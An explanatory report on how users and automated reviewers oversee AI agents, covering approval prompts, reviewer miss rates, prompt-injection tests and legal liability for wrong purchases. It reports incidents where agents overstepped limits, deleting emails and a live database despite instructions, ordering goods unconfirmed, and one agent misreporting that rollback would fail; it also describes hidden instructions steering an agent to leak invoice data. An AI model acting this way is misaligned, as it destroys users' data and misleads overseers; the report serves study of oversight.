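Li and colleagues also replayed 50 work sessions recorded by six developers. Conleash flagged 278 of the 291 actions that went beyond an earlier permission. It therefore usually asks when it should, but users may still approve the overreach. Yan's participants approved two-thirds of the overreach that came back to them after they had chosen "ask". Conleash can also slow the agent down, since its language model took 4.69 seconds to classify each action. Li and colleagues expect that preparing and storing classifications in advance would remove most of this delay.

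A system could also infer permissions from a user's past answers. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked 205 people what data they would let an assistant share in various scenarios. Their model predicted 66.9% of decisions correctly without a history of the person's answers and 85.1% with one, which still left about one in seven wrong. Even a correct prediction can be harmful if the person would have chosen poorly. A model trained on the clicks of Yan's standing-rules group would have learned to approve most overreach.

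### Checking partway through a task

A user who checks only at the end may find that an early mistake has spoiled everything after it. *When Should Users Check?* presents a mathematical model for deciding when an earlier check is worth the interruption. The model builds on a preliminary study of how eight people handled errors. They checked whether the result was right, searched the agent's history for the first mistake, explained the correction and waited while the agent redid the work.

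The model assumes that one wrong step makes every later step wrong until the user corrects it. If the user last verified the work at step *i* and next checks it at step *j*, the expected time still needed is

T(i, j) = C + P(no error) · R(j) + Σ P(first error at m) · [D + F + W + R(m − 1)]

C is the time to confirm the work at step *j*. D is the time to search for the mistake, F is the time to explain the correction, and W is the time the agent needs to redo the work. R is the shortest expected time from a given step to the end. The sum covers every step *m* between the two checks where the first error could occur. A program works backwards from the final step, where the user always checks, to find the fastest schedule.

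As a simplified example of the trade-off, suppose an agent fills a shopping cart in eight steps. Each step takes 20 seconds, and the agent gets it right 87.5% of the time. The user needs ten seconds for a check and three seconds to inspect each past step when looking for a mistake. Should the user check after step four as well as at the end?

There is a 41% chance that the agent makes a mistake in the first four steps. If the user catches it then, the agent avoids having to redo steps five to eight, which saves 80 seconds. That is worth an average of 33 seconds. There is also a 24% chance that the first mistake comes in the second half. In that case, the user doesn't need to inspect the first four steps again, which saves 12 seconds, or about three on average. The extra check costs ten seconds and saves about 36. (This ignores second mistakes and failed corrections, which the full model includes.)

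If the agent got 99% of steps right, the same check would save less than four seconds and would not be worth making. The break-even point is about 97%. The full model showed the same pattern on a 16-step task. The best schedule had a check after nearly every step if the agent got at most 70% of steps right, but only one check, at the end, if it got 99% right.

They then tested the method on 48 people from a university community, who supervised a simulated agent as it shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. When the model placed the checks, participants finished in an average of 229 seconds, compared with 265 seconds when they checked only at the end, which is the 13.54% saving mentioned earlier. Most participants (81%) preferred the extra checks. Almost all of the benefit came when the mistake was early, where the checks cut completion time by about 29%. They cut it by about 2%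 when the mistake came in the middle and increased it by 4.5% when it came late.

The agent made a mistake in six of every seven trials. When nothing goes wrong, an extra check only adds time, so the design would save less time, or none, with a more reliable agent. It also asks for confirmation more often than the design it outperformed. The researchers did not compare it with approval of every step in tests with people, although very frequent checks were slower in their simulations.

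Users may also be bad at deciding for themselves when to check. Participants thought the shopping task was easy and expected few interruptions, but agents often failed at it.

The model measures only time, so a wrong item in a cart and a wrong non-refundable ticket would count the same if both took a minute to redo. The researchers recommend adding money and risk to the calculation and studying mandatory checks for high-stakes actions, no matter how accurate the agent is, but they haven't tested either idea.

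### What the approval screen shows

A well-timed confirmation prompt can still leave out the fact the user needs. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who wants an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals of some invoices. Hidden instructions in a note make the agent copy the full invoice data into a report, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient and file name look fine, and only the earlier steps reveal the problem.

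The researchers recruited 80 volunteers through social media and assigned 20 of them to each of four approval screens. Each participant made 12 decisions, 960 in total, and half of the requests were harmful.

| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
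| Exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| User's original instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Same facts, with related steps linked and the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Nearly three-quarters of the improvement came from giving people more information. The last screen, which Hossain and colleagues designed, contained the same facts as the one before it but stated what the action would do in light of the earlier steps. It may have reduced harmful approvals further, but the adjusted difference could plausibly range from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. When the harm depended on a chain of steps, people approved seven of 30 harmful requests with either screen.

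In ordinary use, far fewer than half of requests are harmful, so the longer screen stops fewer harmful actions for the extra time it takes to read. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful and the results otherwise stay the same. Replacing the short description with the fullest screen would stop one more harmful action in about every 3,200 prompts. Users would spend about 15 more hours on those prompts and refuse about 190 more legitimate requests. If one request in 20 were harmful, stopping one more harmful action would take about 65 prompts, 18 extra minutes and four more refusals of legitimate requests. This is a good reason to reserve detailed screens for the riskiest actions, even before allowing for fatigue.

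### Reviewing finished work

An agent could ask less if users reliably caught its mistakes afterwards. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies run at Microsoft, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, an experimental agent that shows a log of its steps with screenshots.

One task in the first study was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it, and only three participants noticed.

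The second study compared three summaries of completed work. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognised this 39% of the time with a flowchart of its steps and 65% of the time with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between summaries, so the comparison is rough. But many participants who accepted a wrong answer said they did so because the agent's process looked reasonable.

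For the third study, the researchers built a new screen around the requirements and assumptions and linked each to the evidence in the log. Participants judged 77% of answers correctly with the new screen and 73% with the old one, a difference of two answers out of 48. They found errors faster, in 230 seconds instead of 271. But the published averages imply that they caught no more errors with the new screen, accepting 11 of 24 wrong answers with either one.

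It did make them more confident. When participants accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence rose from 3.64 to 4.82 on a seven-point scale. With so few people, the size of the increase is very uncertain. One possible cause is that the screen put a green tick beside each requirement the agent claimed to have met, even if the claim was false. A travel-booking agent's summary could mislead in the same way by ticking "free cancellation" when the agent had misread the hotel's terms.

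### Features that still need testing

The results differ by feature, and some of the most plausible features have only recommendations behind them.

| Feature | Status | Result or reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer prompts after a model sorts the requests | Tested | 44% fewer prompts and no clear change in overreach blocked |
| Broad rules set in advance | Tested | 39% fewer prompts than approval of every action, but more overreach |
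| Narrow permissions granted at the prompt | Partly tested | 42% of actions needed no new prompt; effect on harm unknown |
| Checks during the task | Tested | Time saved when mistakes came early |
| Original instructions and history on the screen | Tested | Fewer harmful approvals, but slower decisions |
| Stated consequences | Tested | Further benefit uncertain |
| Mandatory checks for high-stakes actions | Recommended | Would protect against rare but costly errors |
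| Visible reversibility | Not tested separately | Would show which mistakes are permanent |
| Undo periods | Recommended | Would let reversible actions start without approval |
| Spending limits | Recommended | Would cap the loss |

Yan suggests rules based on amount, but such a rule could fail on the simulated day. The user needed a $35 ride to the airport, while the unrequested insurance and lounge pass cost $12 and $25. Any limit per purchase that allowed the ride would also have allowed both extras. A total budget of $40 would have worked only if the agent booked the ride first. In one of Yan's two sequences, the insurance came first, which would have left $28, too little for the ride but enough for the lounge pass. A spending limit can cap the loss, but it needs to be tied to a purpose to prevent unwanted purchases.

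Showing users whether an action can be undone might help them tell similar actions apart. The deletion category in Yan's experiment included moving a promotional email to the trash, which is easy to undo, and permanently deleting an old work timesheet. A rule that allowed only reversible deletions would have separated them. But telling people that an action is permanent may not be enough. The timesheet prompt already included the word "permanently", and 35% of people who were asked to approve every action still said yes, as did 59% of those in the standing-rules group who saw the prompt. Yan did not test a version without the word, so the word may still have deterred some people.

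For reversible actions, Yan also suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel, followed by a chance to undo. This would do little in the two cases where the assistant read private information, because reading can't be undone. Deleting a public post doesn't help with people who have already seen it. For purchases, the length of the undo period matters most. A traveller in a two-hour meeting would miss a ten-second countdown but could still use a 24-hour cancellation period, provided they checked the booking and noticed the mistake.

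## Can an automated check stand in for the user's approval?

Automated review blocks most commands that are plainly dangerous, and in Anthropic's experiment it caught far more of them than the testers did. It does much worse when the user's request doesn't make clear how far the agent may go. Nearly all the evidence concerns coding agents, and most of it comes from the companies that sell them.

### What happens instead of a prompt

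Inside its sandbox, Codex can read files, edit files in a chosen folder and run local commands, but it cannot use the internet. For anything else, the reviewing agent receives the visible conversation, the relevant earlier actions and the exact request, then allows or denies the request.

After a denial, Codex has to find a safer way to continue or ask the user. According to OpenAI, the agent's turn ends after three denials in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews. The user can approve a denied action for one retry, but the reviewer checks it again and may still refuse.

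Claude Code sorts actions differently. In the system Anthropic described in March 2026, actions that could not change anything, such as searching files, ran without review. So did edits inside the project folder, which programmers can usually reverse. The reviewing model checked all other actions in two stages. It first made a quick yes-or-no decision, leaning towards blocking. If it flagged an action, it then reasoned about the action before deciding. The model received the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, which might have swayed it.

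When the check blocks an action, the agent looks for another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. If the check runs on Anthropic's server and doesn't return a decision, Claude Code denies the action, according to Anthropic's documentation.

### How many interruptions disappear

In OpenAI's snapshot of 10,000 actions by Codex, manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times. The automated reviewer denied seven of those 720 requests, and Codex turned to the user only three times. Trębacz and colleagues warn that these proportions depend on the kind of work and on how the user has set up the sandbox.

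The snapshot doesn't show whether the reviewer decided correctly. Suppose all seven denials were justified. If the reviewer catches 90% of harmful requests, it probably let about one through, but if it catches only half, it let through about seven. Either way it would have approved 713 of 720 requests, so we can infer very little about safety from a 99% approval rate.

### Two ways to be wrong

The false-positive rate is the share of harmless actions that the check blocks. The false-negative rate is the share of harmful actions that it lets through. A stricter check usually lowers the false-negative rate and raises the false-positive rate.

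Anthropic measured both in March, using 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, 52 real cases of overreach, and 1,000 artificial attempts to send private data to outsiders.

| Version of the check | Harmless actions blocked | Real overreach missed | Artificial data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick first stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages, as released | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

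The second stage prevents about 810 unnecessary blocks per 10,000 harmless actions, but the full system misses real overreach about two and a half times as often as the first stage alone. Like a company that removes confirmation prompts, Anthropic accepted more missed overreach in exchange for fewer interruptions. The practical reason was that Claude Code goes back to asking the user once a session reaches twenty blocks. That would take about 235 harmless actions at the first stage's false-positive rate of 8.5%, compared with about 5,000 at the full system's 0.4%.

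The 17% is about nine of 52 cases, which is consistent with a true rate from 9% to 30%. The sample also includes only actions that an employee refused or that someone flagged afterwards. It omits overreach that nobody noticed, which the reviewing model may be worse at catching.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model correctly identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, it might treat approval of one action as permission for a similar one later. A user who reads a confirmation prompt knows what they meant to allow, while a second model has to infer it from the conversation.

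OpenAI's results for Codex look similar, although its dangerous cases were mostly artificial. Trębacz and colleagues report that the automated reviewer denied 90.3% of overreaching requests. It denied 99.3% of requests caused by prompt injection in three categories of attack, and 90.2% when the test also included destructive deletions and data tampering. They add that most of the additional misses were not serious enough to block, and that the researchers often agreed with the reviewer.

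They also tested the reviewer on requests that OpenAI's employees had approved, and it approved 99.1% of them. The other 0.9% would be false positives if the employees had always been right, but some may have approved a request without reading it, so the reviewer could have been right to deny it. OpenAI's testers found that the reviewer sometimes approved commands it should have stopped, and the company says users should not treat it as a security guarantee.

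### The planted commands, again

In August, Anthropic published the comparison that best supports automated review. Auto mode blocked 89% of the planted commands (937 of 1,053), compared with 13.6% for the human testers. Its block rate did not fall as sessions got longer.

Auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved, while the testers refused only six that auto mode allowed. Asking these testers to approve everything that passed the check would have raised the share caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers caught about 5% of the commands that auto mode missed, compared with 15% of those it blocked, so the missed commands were probably harder for people to recognise too.

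The 89% does not show that auto mode improved after March, when it caught 83% of real overreach. The planted commands were meant to be clearly dangerous, while the March cases came from agents trying to be helpful. Blocking a command to wipe a disk takes less knowledge of the user's wishes than deciding whether "tidy up" covers a particular folder.

Better evidence of improvement comes from Apollo Research, a British AI safety company that tested auto mode with artificial attacks. After Anthropic strengthened the check, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. These figures cover both attacks that Apollo had shared with Anthropic and a set that Apollo had withheld. They may overstate the improvement, because Anthropic could prepare for the shared attacks. On the withheld set, auto mode caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had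 previously caught.

### Harm in flagged sessions

From May to June 2026, Anthropic also examined sessions from ordinary use that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts whose owners had agreed to share their data. A model rated the severity of any harm from 0 to 10, and how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. A severity rating of 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live database.

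Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained harm of at least that severity that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

These are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't show how often harm occurs in each mode. Suppose each mode has 100,000 sessions and Anthropic flags 1,000 of the manual ones. At 6.3%, 63 of those contain serious unrequested harm. If Anthropic flags 3,000 auto mode sessions, perhaps because they run longer, 2.4% is 72, so auto mode has more harmful sessions overall. If it flags only 500, auto mode has 12, and its advantage is larger than the percentages suggest. Auto mode does worse if Anthropic flags its sessions more than about 2.6 times as often as manual ones. Anthropic did not publish how often it flagged either.

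The two groups of users may also have differed. Auto mode was still optional, and someone working on a live database had good reason to keep approving actions manually. Such a user could cause more serious harm even while reading every prompt. Longer sessions in auto mode would bias the comparison the other way, because they give an agent more opportunities to do damage.

It is also unclear how the grading model treated consent. A user who read a prompt and knowingly approved a risky step might not have "explicitly asked" for it, so some of the 6.3% could be risks that people chose to take. Anthropic says the gap held at every level of severity it tested, so a few borderline ratings are less likely to explain the gap. But the problem of how the sessions entered the sample remains.

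### Tests by outsiders

The independent results are much less favourable. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode soon after its release with 128 requests about managing software systems. Each request had a clear goal, but the researchers deliberately left out something important, such as exactly which items the agent could change. The agent took 253 actions that changed something.

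Auto mode let through 81.0% of the actions that went too far, partly because 93 of the 253 actions counted as routine and never reached the reviewing model. Even among the 160 it reviewed, the model missed 70.3% of the harmful actions, and it blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones.

The reviewing model therefore blocked about 30% of harmful actions and 32% of harmless ones, so on these requests it was no better than chance at telling them apart. Ji and colleagues say their result doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because they chose unusually ambiguous tasks. They also tested the April 2026 version, and Anthropic has since given the reviewing model more information about the user's project. Still, the test suggests that Anthropic's average depends heavily on how clearly people word their requests.

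In a later test, *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a modest benefit from auto mode. They gave coding agents 682 tasks in which an obvious way of doing the work would cause harm. Harm occurred in 14.8% of tasks with auto mode and 19.7% with no approval. But with auto mode the agent also completed fewer tasks without harm, 44.0% instead of 57.4%. The researchers ran the two conditions in different software, which may explain part of both differences. They also replaced Anthropic's agent and reviewing model with other companies' models, so they did not test the product that customers use. And they were promoting their own rival check, which scored better.

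| Test | Who produced it | Harmful cases | Missed by the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' sessions, March | Anthropic | 52 real cases of overreach | 17% |
| Artificial overreach, April | OpenAI | Number not given | 9.7% |
| Ambiguous requests, April | Ji and colleagues | Part of a set of 253 actions | 81.0% |
| Planted commands, August | Anthropic, with an outside company recording the human answers | 1,053 clearly dangerous commands | 11% |

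The rates in the table differ mainly because the researchers chose different kinds of harmful actions. The rates can't be averaged into one miss rate, and the second row can't be used to rank Codex above Claude Code.

### Tired users or careful ones?

Supporters of automated review compare it with how people handled approval prompts before. In *Claude Code, Codex and Agentic Coding #7*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz grants that auto mode isn't entirely safe, but points out that many people had been clicking "yes" mostly without thinking. Anthropic set itself a similar standard in August, when it asked whether auto mode was at least as safe as an average user clicking through prompts.

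In March, Anthropic wrote that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for people who carefully approve every action by hand. To do better than the automated check, these people would have to catch more than 89% of the planted commands, or more than 83% of the real overreach from March. On the ambiguous requests that Ji and colleagues used, catching one harmful action in five would be enough. Nobody has published how well people do on those requests.

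A default can therefore protect the average user better and still make some users less safe. Suppose 80% of users catch 14% of harmful actions and the other 20% catch 95%. (The 80/20 split and the 95% are invented.) If all users face the same risks, manual approval stops about 30% of the harm, compared with 83% for the automated check. But if the careful users do the riskiest work and face four-fifths of the potential harm, manual approval stops 79%. The check is then only slightly better overall, and the careful users are worse off unless they switch back to manual approval.

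Anthropic wrote in March that auto mode was meant for people who would otherwise bypass all checks, and for work where careful approval wasn't worth the effort. When auto mode became the default in August, it mainly reached other people, who had been getting prompts. But some of the people it reached had written rules that let nearly any command run. Auto mode sets such rules aside, so these users gained a check.

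Willison accepts that the check is better than constant prompts, but pointed out that it would have allowed 11% of the planted commands. He would rather limit which data and tools an agent can reach. When auto mode launched, he wrote that he trusted a sandbox with fixed limits far more than a check by another model, because a model may decide the same case differently each time. Codex combines the two by default when Auto-review is on. But a sandbox with no internet access is of little use to someone who wants to book a flight.

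Anthropic also has a conflict of interest, because it writes the default rules, decides which results to publish, and benefits when agents stop less often. If it relaxes the check, customers will notice fewer blocks long before they notice more harm. Both companies let users read and change the reviewer's rules, which helps somewhat, but outsiders cannot examine the sessions behind the published rates. To its credit, Anthropic published the 17% miss rate and told careful users that they might be worse off if they switched.

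Anthropic's reading of the evidence is sometimes generous, though. It reports that about 10% of sessions at the payroll company Gusto included a blocked action, and calls this evidence that auto mode is "doing real work". At the 0.4% false-positive rate from March, a session of 26 actions, all harmless, would have about a 10% chance of at least one block. The blocks at Gusto could therefore be largely false alarms.

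For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions. Vorwerck describes an engineer who uses auto mode for all his own coding but returns to manual approval for work that affects other teams. Human reviewers have had poor results, but the advice could still make sense if people pay more attention to a few prompts they asked for than to hundreds they didn't. That is plausible, though the experiment with planted commands didn't test it. Users also have to recognise that a task is high-stakes before the agent starts, and remember to change the mode.

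### From code to purchases and messages

Anthropic says it used its findings to strengthen auto mode in all its products before announcing it as the default in most Claude apps. But its published results cover only Claude Code. Three features that help a check on code are weaker or missing when an agent shops or writes emails.

Programmers often name the file or command they have in mind, while consumers leave much more to the agent. The traveller going to Lisbon gave a city, a weekend and a budget, which left the agent to choose the hotel, the room and the cancellation terms. Anthropic's reviewing model is supposed to treat anything the agent chose as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. If it applied that rule strictly, it would block almost every booking. If it treated "book a hotel" as permission for any room within the budget, it would allow a non-refundable one the traveller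 never wanted.

A coding agent can also do most of its work where mistakes are easy to reverse. In OpenAI's snapshot, 93% of actions stayed inside the sandbox. A shopping agent can read pages freely, but its useful actions happen on another company's website, and a refund depends on that company.

When an automated check blocks a coding agent, the agent can often take a safer route, such as deleting one file instead of a whole folder. An agent blocked from making a payment has few alternatives. If it was booking a hotel room, it can look for a refundable one, but if the traveller hasn't agreed to the purchase, somebody has to ask them. Automated review would therefore prevent fewer interruptions for purchases than it does for coding.

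Even recognising what an action does can be difficult outside code. Yan had a language model label 100 unfamiliar tools that an agent might use, and compared its labels with people's. The model identified the main action correctly for 90.0% of the tools, but matched the full set of actions for only 69.0%. It agreed with people on how sensitive the data was 77.8% of the time. Yan deliberately included ambiguous and high-stakes tools, so a model would probably do better on a typical selection, but wrong labels matter most in cases such as payments and private messages.

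So far, companies have mostly not used automated review to approve actions involving money. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Work as an agent that could work on a project for hours, but still stressed that it would wait for users to "approve important actions", according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI wants its new tool to do your work for you* (2026). Anthropic bars Claude in Chrome from making purchases in any mode, and the agent needs the user's permission to enter sensitive information even when automated review is on.

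Email has less protection. Anthropic does not list sending a message among the actions it prohibits in Chrome or those that always need permission. It only advises users to watch such work closely. Under the default in the newer side panel, an email could therefore go out after only the model has checked it. The check looks for dangers such as leaked data or injected instructions, so it could pass a message accepting a hotel's offer that the traveller meant to refuse.

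## What has gone wrong when agents acted unasked, and who bears the loss?

In the best-known cases of agents destroying data, the user had told the agent to ask first, but nothing in the product enforced the instruction. The user usually bears the loss, at least at first. After a wrong purchase, the user may have a claim against the seller, the card company or the agent's maker, but the claim tends to be weaker if the user tapped "approve". The rules differ between countries, and most predate consumer agents.

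### An inbox, a database and a dozen eggs

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's Superintelligence Labs, let OpenClaw sort a test inbox for weeks, and it did well. In February 2026 she connected it to her real inbox, asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". The agent deleted more than 200 emails anyway (TechBriefly, 2026). Yue used her phone to order it to stop, but it didn't, so she had to run to her computer and kill the processes there, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*.

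Yue's confirmation rule for the agent existed only as a sentence in the chat. Dataconomy reported that the size of the real inbox triggered a technical process that removed her instruction. A model can work with only a limited amount of text at once, so the software condenses long sessions and can lose early instructions. A confirmation prompt built into the mail connection would have appeared even after the model lost the instruction. Yan cites the case to show that an instruction in ordinary language is not necessarily an enforced limit.

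The account comes from Yue's own posts, which included screenshots of the conversation. When she confronted the agent, it replied, "I violated it. You're right to be upset." The reply shows that the model could restate the rule afterwards, but not why it broke the rule. Yue had nobody to hold liable for the loss, since OpenClaw is free software licensed without any warranty.

The second case involved a business. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was testing a coding agent from Replit. He had declared a freeze on changes. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) reports that he had told the agent not to change any code without permission. The agent deleted his live database anyway. Fortune (2025) reported that the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

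The permanent damage was smaller than it first seemed. The agent wrongly told Lemkin that restoring an earlier version would not work, which could have stopped him from trying, but he recovered the data himself. The Stack pointed out that Replit's introductory documentation already described a way to roll back the whole project, including database changes.

Within days, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company would automatically keep test databases separate from live ones, improve its rollback, and add a mode in which the agent could plan but not change anything. Unlike a confirmation prompt, separate databases protect a customer who isn't paying attention.

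The best-known mistaken purchase is much smaller. In February 2025 Geoffrey Fowler, a columnist at the Washington Post, asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs. It ordered a dozen through the delivery service Instacart for $31.43, including fees, without showing him the confirmation prompt it was supposed to show. OpenAI acknowledged the mistake. Operator had sometimes failed to ask for confirmation in OpenAI's own tests, so an occasional unapproved order was to be expected.

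Nobody approved the harmful action in any of these three cases, so they show what can happen when a stop is missing or fails. They are not evidence of how often people approve harmful actions by mistake.

### What 290 reports have in common

A larger collection covers only coding agents. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), from two American universities and Microsoft Research, analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files, from February 2024 to March 2026. Most came from GitHub, where programmers report software faults. The researchers left out cases in which the user had explicitly requested the destructive action. They classified 158 reports as confirmed harm, 49 as demonstrations of an attack, and 83 as weaknesses with no demonstrated effect.

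Most reports had more than one cause. The software around the model, which is supposed to restrict it, contributed to 218, and the model itself to 168. The user's review contributed to 105:

- In 80 reports, the user had set the agent to run actions without asking.
- In 31, a prompt appeared but did not tell the user enough.

The two figures add up to 111, so at least six reports involve both.

Calling all of these failures of user review is a little unfair. In the first group, the user had given up reviewing. Zhong and colleagues say this was often because the alternative was hundreds of prompts per session. In the second group, reading more carefully might not have helped. A prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code that file contains.

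The classification has no category for a user who approved a clear prompt without reading it, which is the failure Anthropic's planted commands were designed to reveal. Such cases may be counted under other categories, or people may not post about them. So we can't use the count of 105 to estimate how common careless approval is.

A permission loosened for one task can stay loosened after the task is done. In one of the reports, a user of the coding tool Cursor turned off its deletion protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project.

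Yue's experience was not unusual. In 56 reports, the model failed to follow an explicit instruction. It ignored the instruction in 38 of them, and in 28 the software dropped the instruction when it condensed a long session (some reports involve both). A better model might ignore fewer instructions, but it still couldn't follow those the software had dropped.

Where the outcome was known, 40% of the incidents and attacks caused at least some permanent loss, 29% took the user substantial effort to repair, and 31% were easy to reverse. Most users noticed the harm immediately, but about one in ten found out only later. This matters for any plan to replace approval with checking afterwards.

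Zhong and colleagues propose moving the user's review to the end of the agent's work. Their file system, YoloFS, holds an agent's changes in a separate area until the user accepts them, and asks beforehand only about sensitive access, such as reading a password file. They tested it on 11 tasks with hidden damage. The agent noticed and undid the damage in eight of them. In the other three, the changes had not yet been accepted, so a careful user could have rejected them. On 112 routine tasks, the agent succeeded as often as with ordinary software, about 99% of the time, and needed less input from the user.

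The inventors tested their own system, and their tests don't show how many users would spot the damage in a final review. The approach also works only for changes to the user's own files, not for a hotel charge.

### Why reports give no rate of harm

Collections of incidents show how things go wrong, but not how often. Calculating a rate requires the number of sessions in which harm could have occurred, and public reports don't include it. These reports also omit losses that nobody noticed or posted about.

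Suppose two agents each destroy files in one session out of 100,000. The first runs ten million sessions a year, and a fifth of the people affected complain on a public page. The second runs two million sessions, and only 2% complain in public, because its maker handles complaints by email. The first agent will collect about 20 public reports and the second will probably have none, although they are equally dangerous. Because public reports depend on how much an agent is used and how often people complain publicly, the study's 97 reports about Claude Code and 37 about Cursor can't be used to rank the two products by safety.

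Automatic approval contributed to 80 of 290 reports, or 28%. That is close to the 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions that start in bypass mode, but the similarity doesn't show that bypass mode is hardly riskier than other modes. The reports cover 13 products and include weaknesses that had harmed nobody, while the 25% covers one product in a later period. People who switch off the prompts may also complain less, because they know they accepted the risk. The comparison could therefore overstate or understate the risk of bypass mode.

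### Following a wrong booking to the person who pays

Suppose the traveller's agent books a non-refundable hotel room in Lisbon for a weekend in the wrong month. The hotel holds the room and charges €300. The traveller could try to recover the money from the hotel, the card company or the company that makes the agent.

The hotel has the strongest position, because it fulfilled the booking. In the United States, the main rule is in the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that every state except New York has adopted. Under the Act, two programs can form a binding contract even if no person looks at the terms. The Act's term for such a program is "electronic agent", which covers ordinary online order systems as well as AI agents.

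The Act lets a person cancel a mistaken order in some circumstances. The person must have made the error while dealing with somebody else's electronic agent, and that program must have given no opportunity to prevent or correct it. On learning of the error, the person must also:

- promptly tell the other side about the error
- take reasonable steps to return what they received
- not have used or benefited from it.

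A seller can't remove this right in its terms, but it can easily avoid it by giving buyers a chance to catch mistakes. The official commentary on the Act gives the example of a confirmation screen that repeats the order before the buyer sends it. A buyer who overlooks a wrong quantity on that screen can no longer use this rule. Sellers therefore benefit from offering a check, whether or not buyers read it.

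The rule is a poor fit when the buyer uses an AI agent. The Act protects a person from an error "made by the individual", and here the agent typed the wrong month. A court might treat the agent's error as the traveller's own. But then the hotel could argue that the buyer had a chance to correct the dates because its page displayed them before payment, even though only the agent saw that page. The traveller would have to rely on the general law of mistake, which is usually harder to use when the other side had no reason to suspect an error.

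European law has similar checks and a similar gap. Online sellers must let customers find and correct input errors before ordering, and the order button must make clear that pressing it commits the customer to pay. But an agent can press a correctly labelled button that its user never sees. European consumers can return most goods bought online within 14 days without giving a reason, so a user could return the wrong headphones. That right does not cover a hotel room booked for specific dates.

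### The card company

The traveller could instead ask the card company to reverse the payment. This works best for payments the customer did not authorise. American law limits a credit card holder's liability for unauthorised use to $50, but use by someone with actual, implied or apparent authority doesn't count as unauthorised. The same is generally true of a debit card payment made by someone the customer gave the card to, unless the customer had told the bank to stop accepting that person's payments.

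Legislators writing the rules on card liability had in mind a cardholder who lends a card to a friend. If courts treat an AI agent like that friend, a traveller who connected a card to an agent will probably have to pay for a hotel room it booked unasked. Complaining that goods did not arrive as agreed won't help either, because the hotel offered the room and dates on the booking.

In the European Union, the bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment at once, and its record that somebody used the card is not necessarily enough to prove that the customer authorised the payment. These rules help a traveller whose agent paid without asking, as Operator did when it bought the eggs. They do little for a traveller who paid for a booking in the wrong month and confirmed the payment with a fingerprint under the EU's authentication rule, because that traveller authorised the payment.

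British credit card holders can also claim under Section 75, which covers purchases between £100 and £30,000 and makes the card company liable alongside the seller if the seller misrepresented something or broke the contract. Media Drum World's *Meta's Muse AI shopper* (2026) reports that, according to the consumer organisation Which?, it isn't yet known whether Section 75 or the card schemes' own refund process applies to purchases through an AI platform. Even if Section 75 applies, it would not help the traveller much, because the hotel kept its side of the contract.

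When a bank refunds a customer, it can sometimes recover the money from the seller, so both have an interest in proving what the customer allowed. In November 2026 Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) asked regulated firms to consider whether to accept payments instructed by an agent, and what liabilities they would take on. The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms* reports that the FCA also expects firms to work out how to establish that they are dealing with an agent, what the customer has consented to and what the agent may do.

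### What a record of authorisation can prove

Payment companies have started to build such records. Google published one scheme, the Agent Payments Protocol, in September 2025. In that version, a buyer who is present digitally signs the exact contents and price of the cart. A buyer who will be away signs an instruction in advance, with conditions such as a price limit, and the agent may buy only within them. The bank and the seller can later use the signed record to check whether the agent followed its instructions.

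Media Drum World reports that in a British trial in November 2026, an agent bought nine small pizzas from Papa John's under a mandate agreed with Lloyds Bank. The mandate set a maximum for each payment and each month, and the agent never received the account's security details. TrueLayer, the payment firm in the trial, said existing buyer protections would apply if an agent ordered the wrong product.

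How far a record protects the buyer depends on what it contains. Suppose the traveller signs only a €600 limit. The agent's €300 booking for the wrong month complies with that mandate, so the record helps the hotel and the bank. If the traveller had also signed the dates, the record would show that the agent broke its instructions. If the traveller signed a final cart that displayed the wrong month, the record would show that the traveller agreed to it.

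Signatures therefore settle disputes most clearly when an agent exceeded its limits. They work against a user who missed an error, because a signature proves that the user agreed but not that they checked the details. But a mandate with a firm cap also prevents some harm, since the bank can refuse a payment above the limit even if neither the user nor the agent notices the problem.

### The company that makes the agent

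The remaining party to claim against is the company whose agent made the mistake, and its terms of service are the first obstacle. When Meta launched its agent Muse in Britain on 24 November 2026, Meta warned in its terms that outputs could be inaccurate and that actions might not be completed as intended.

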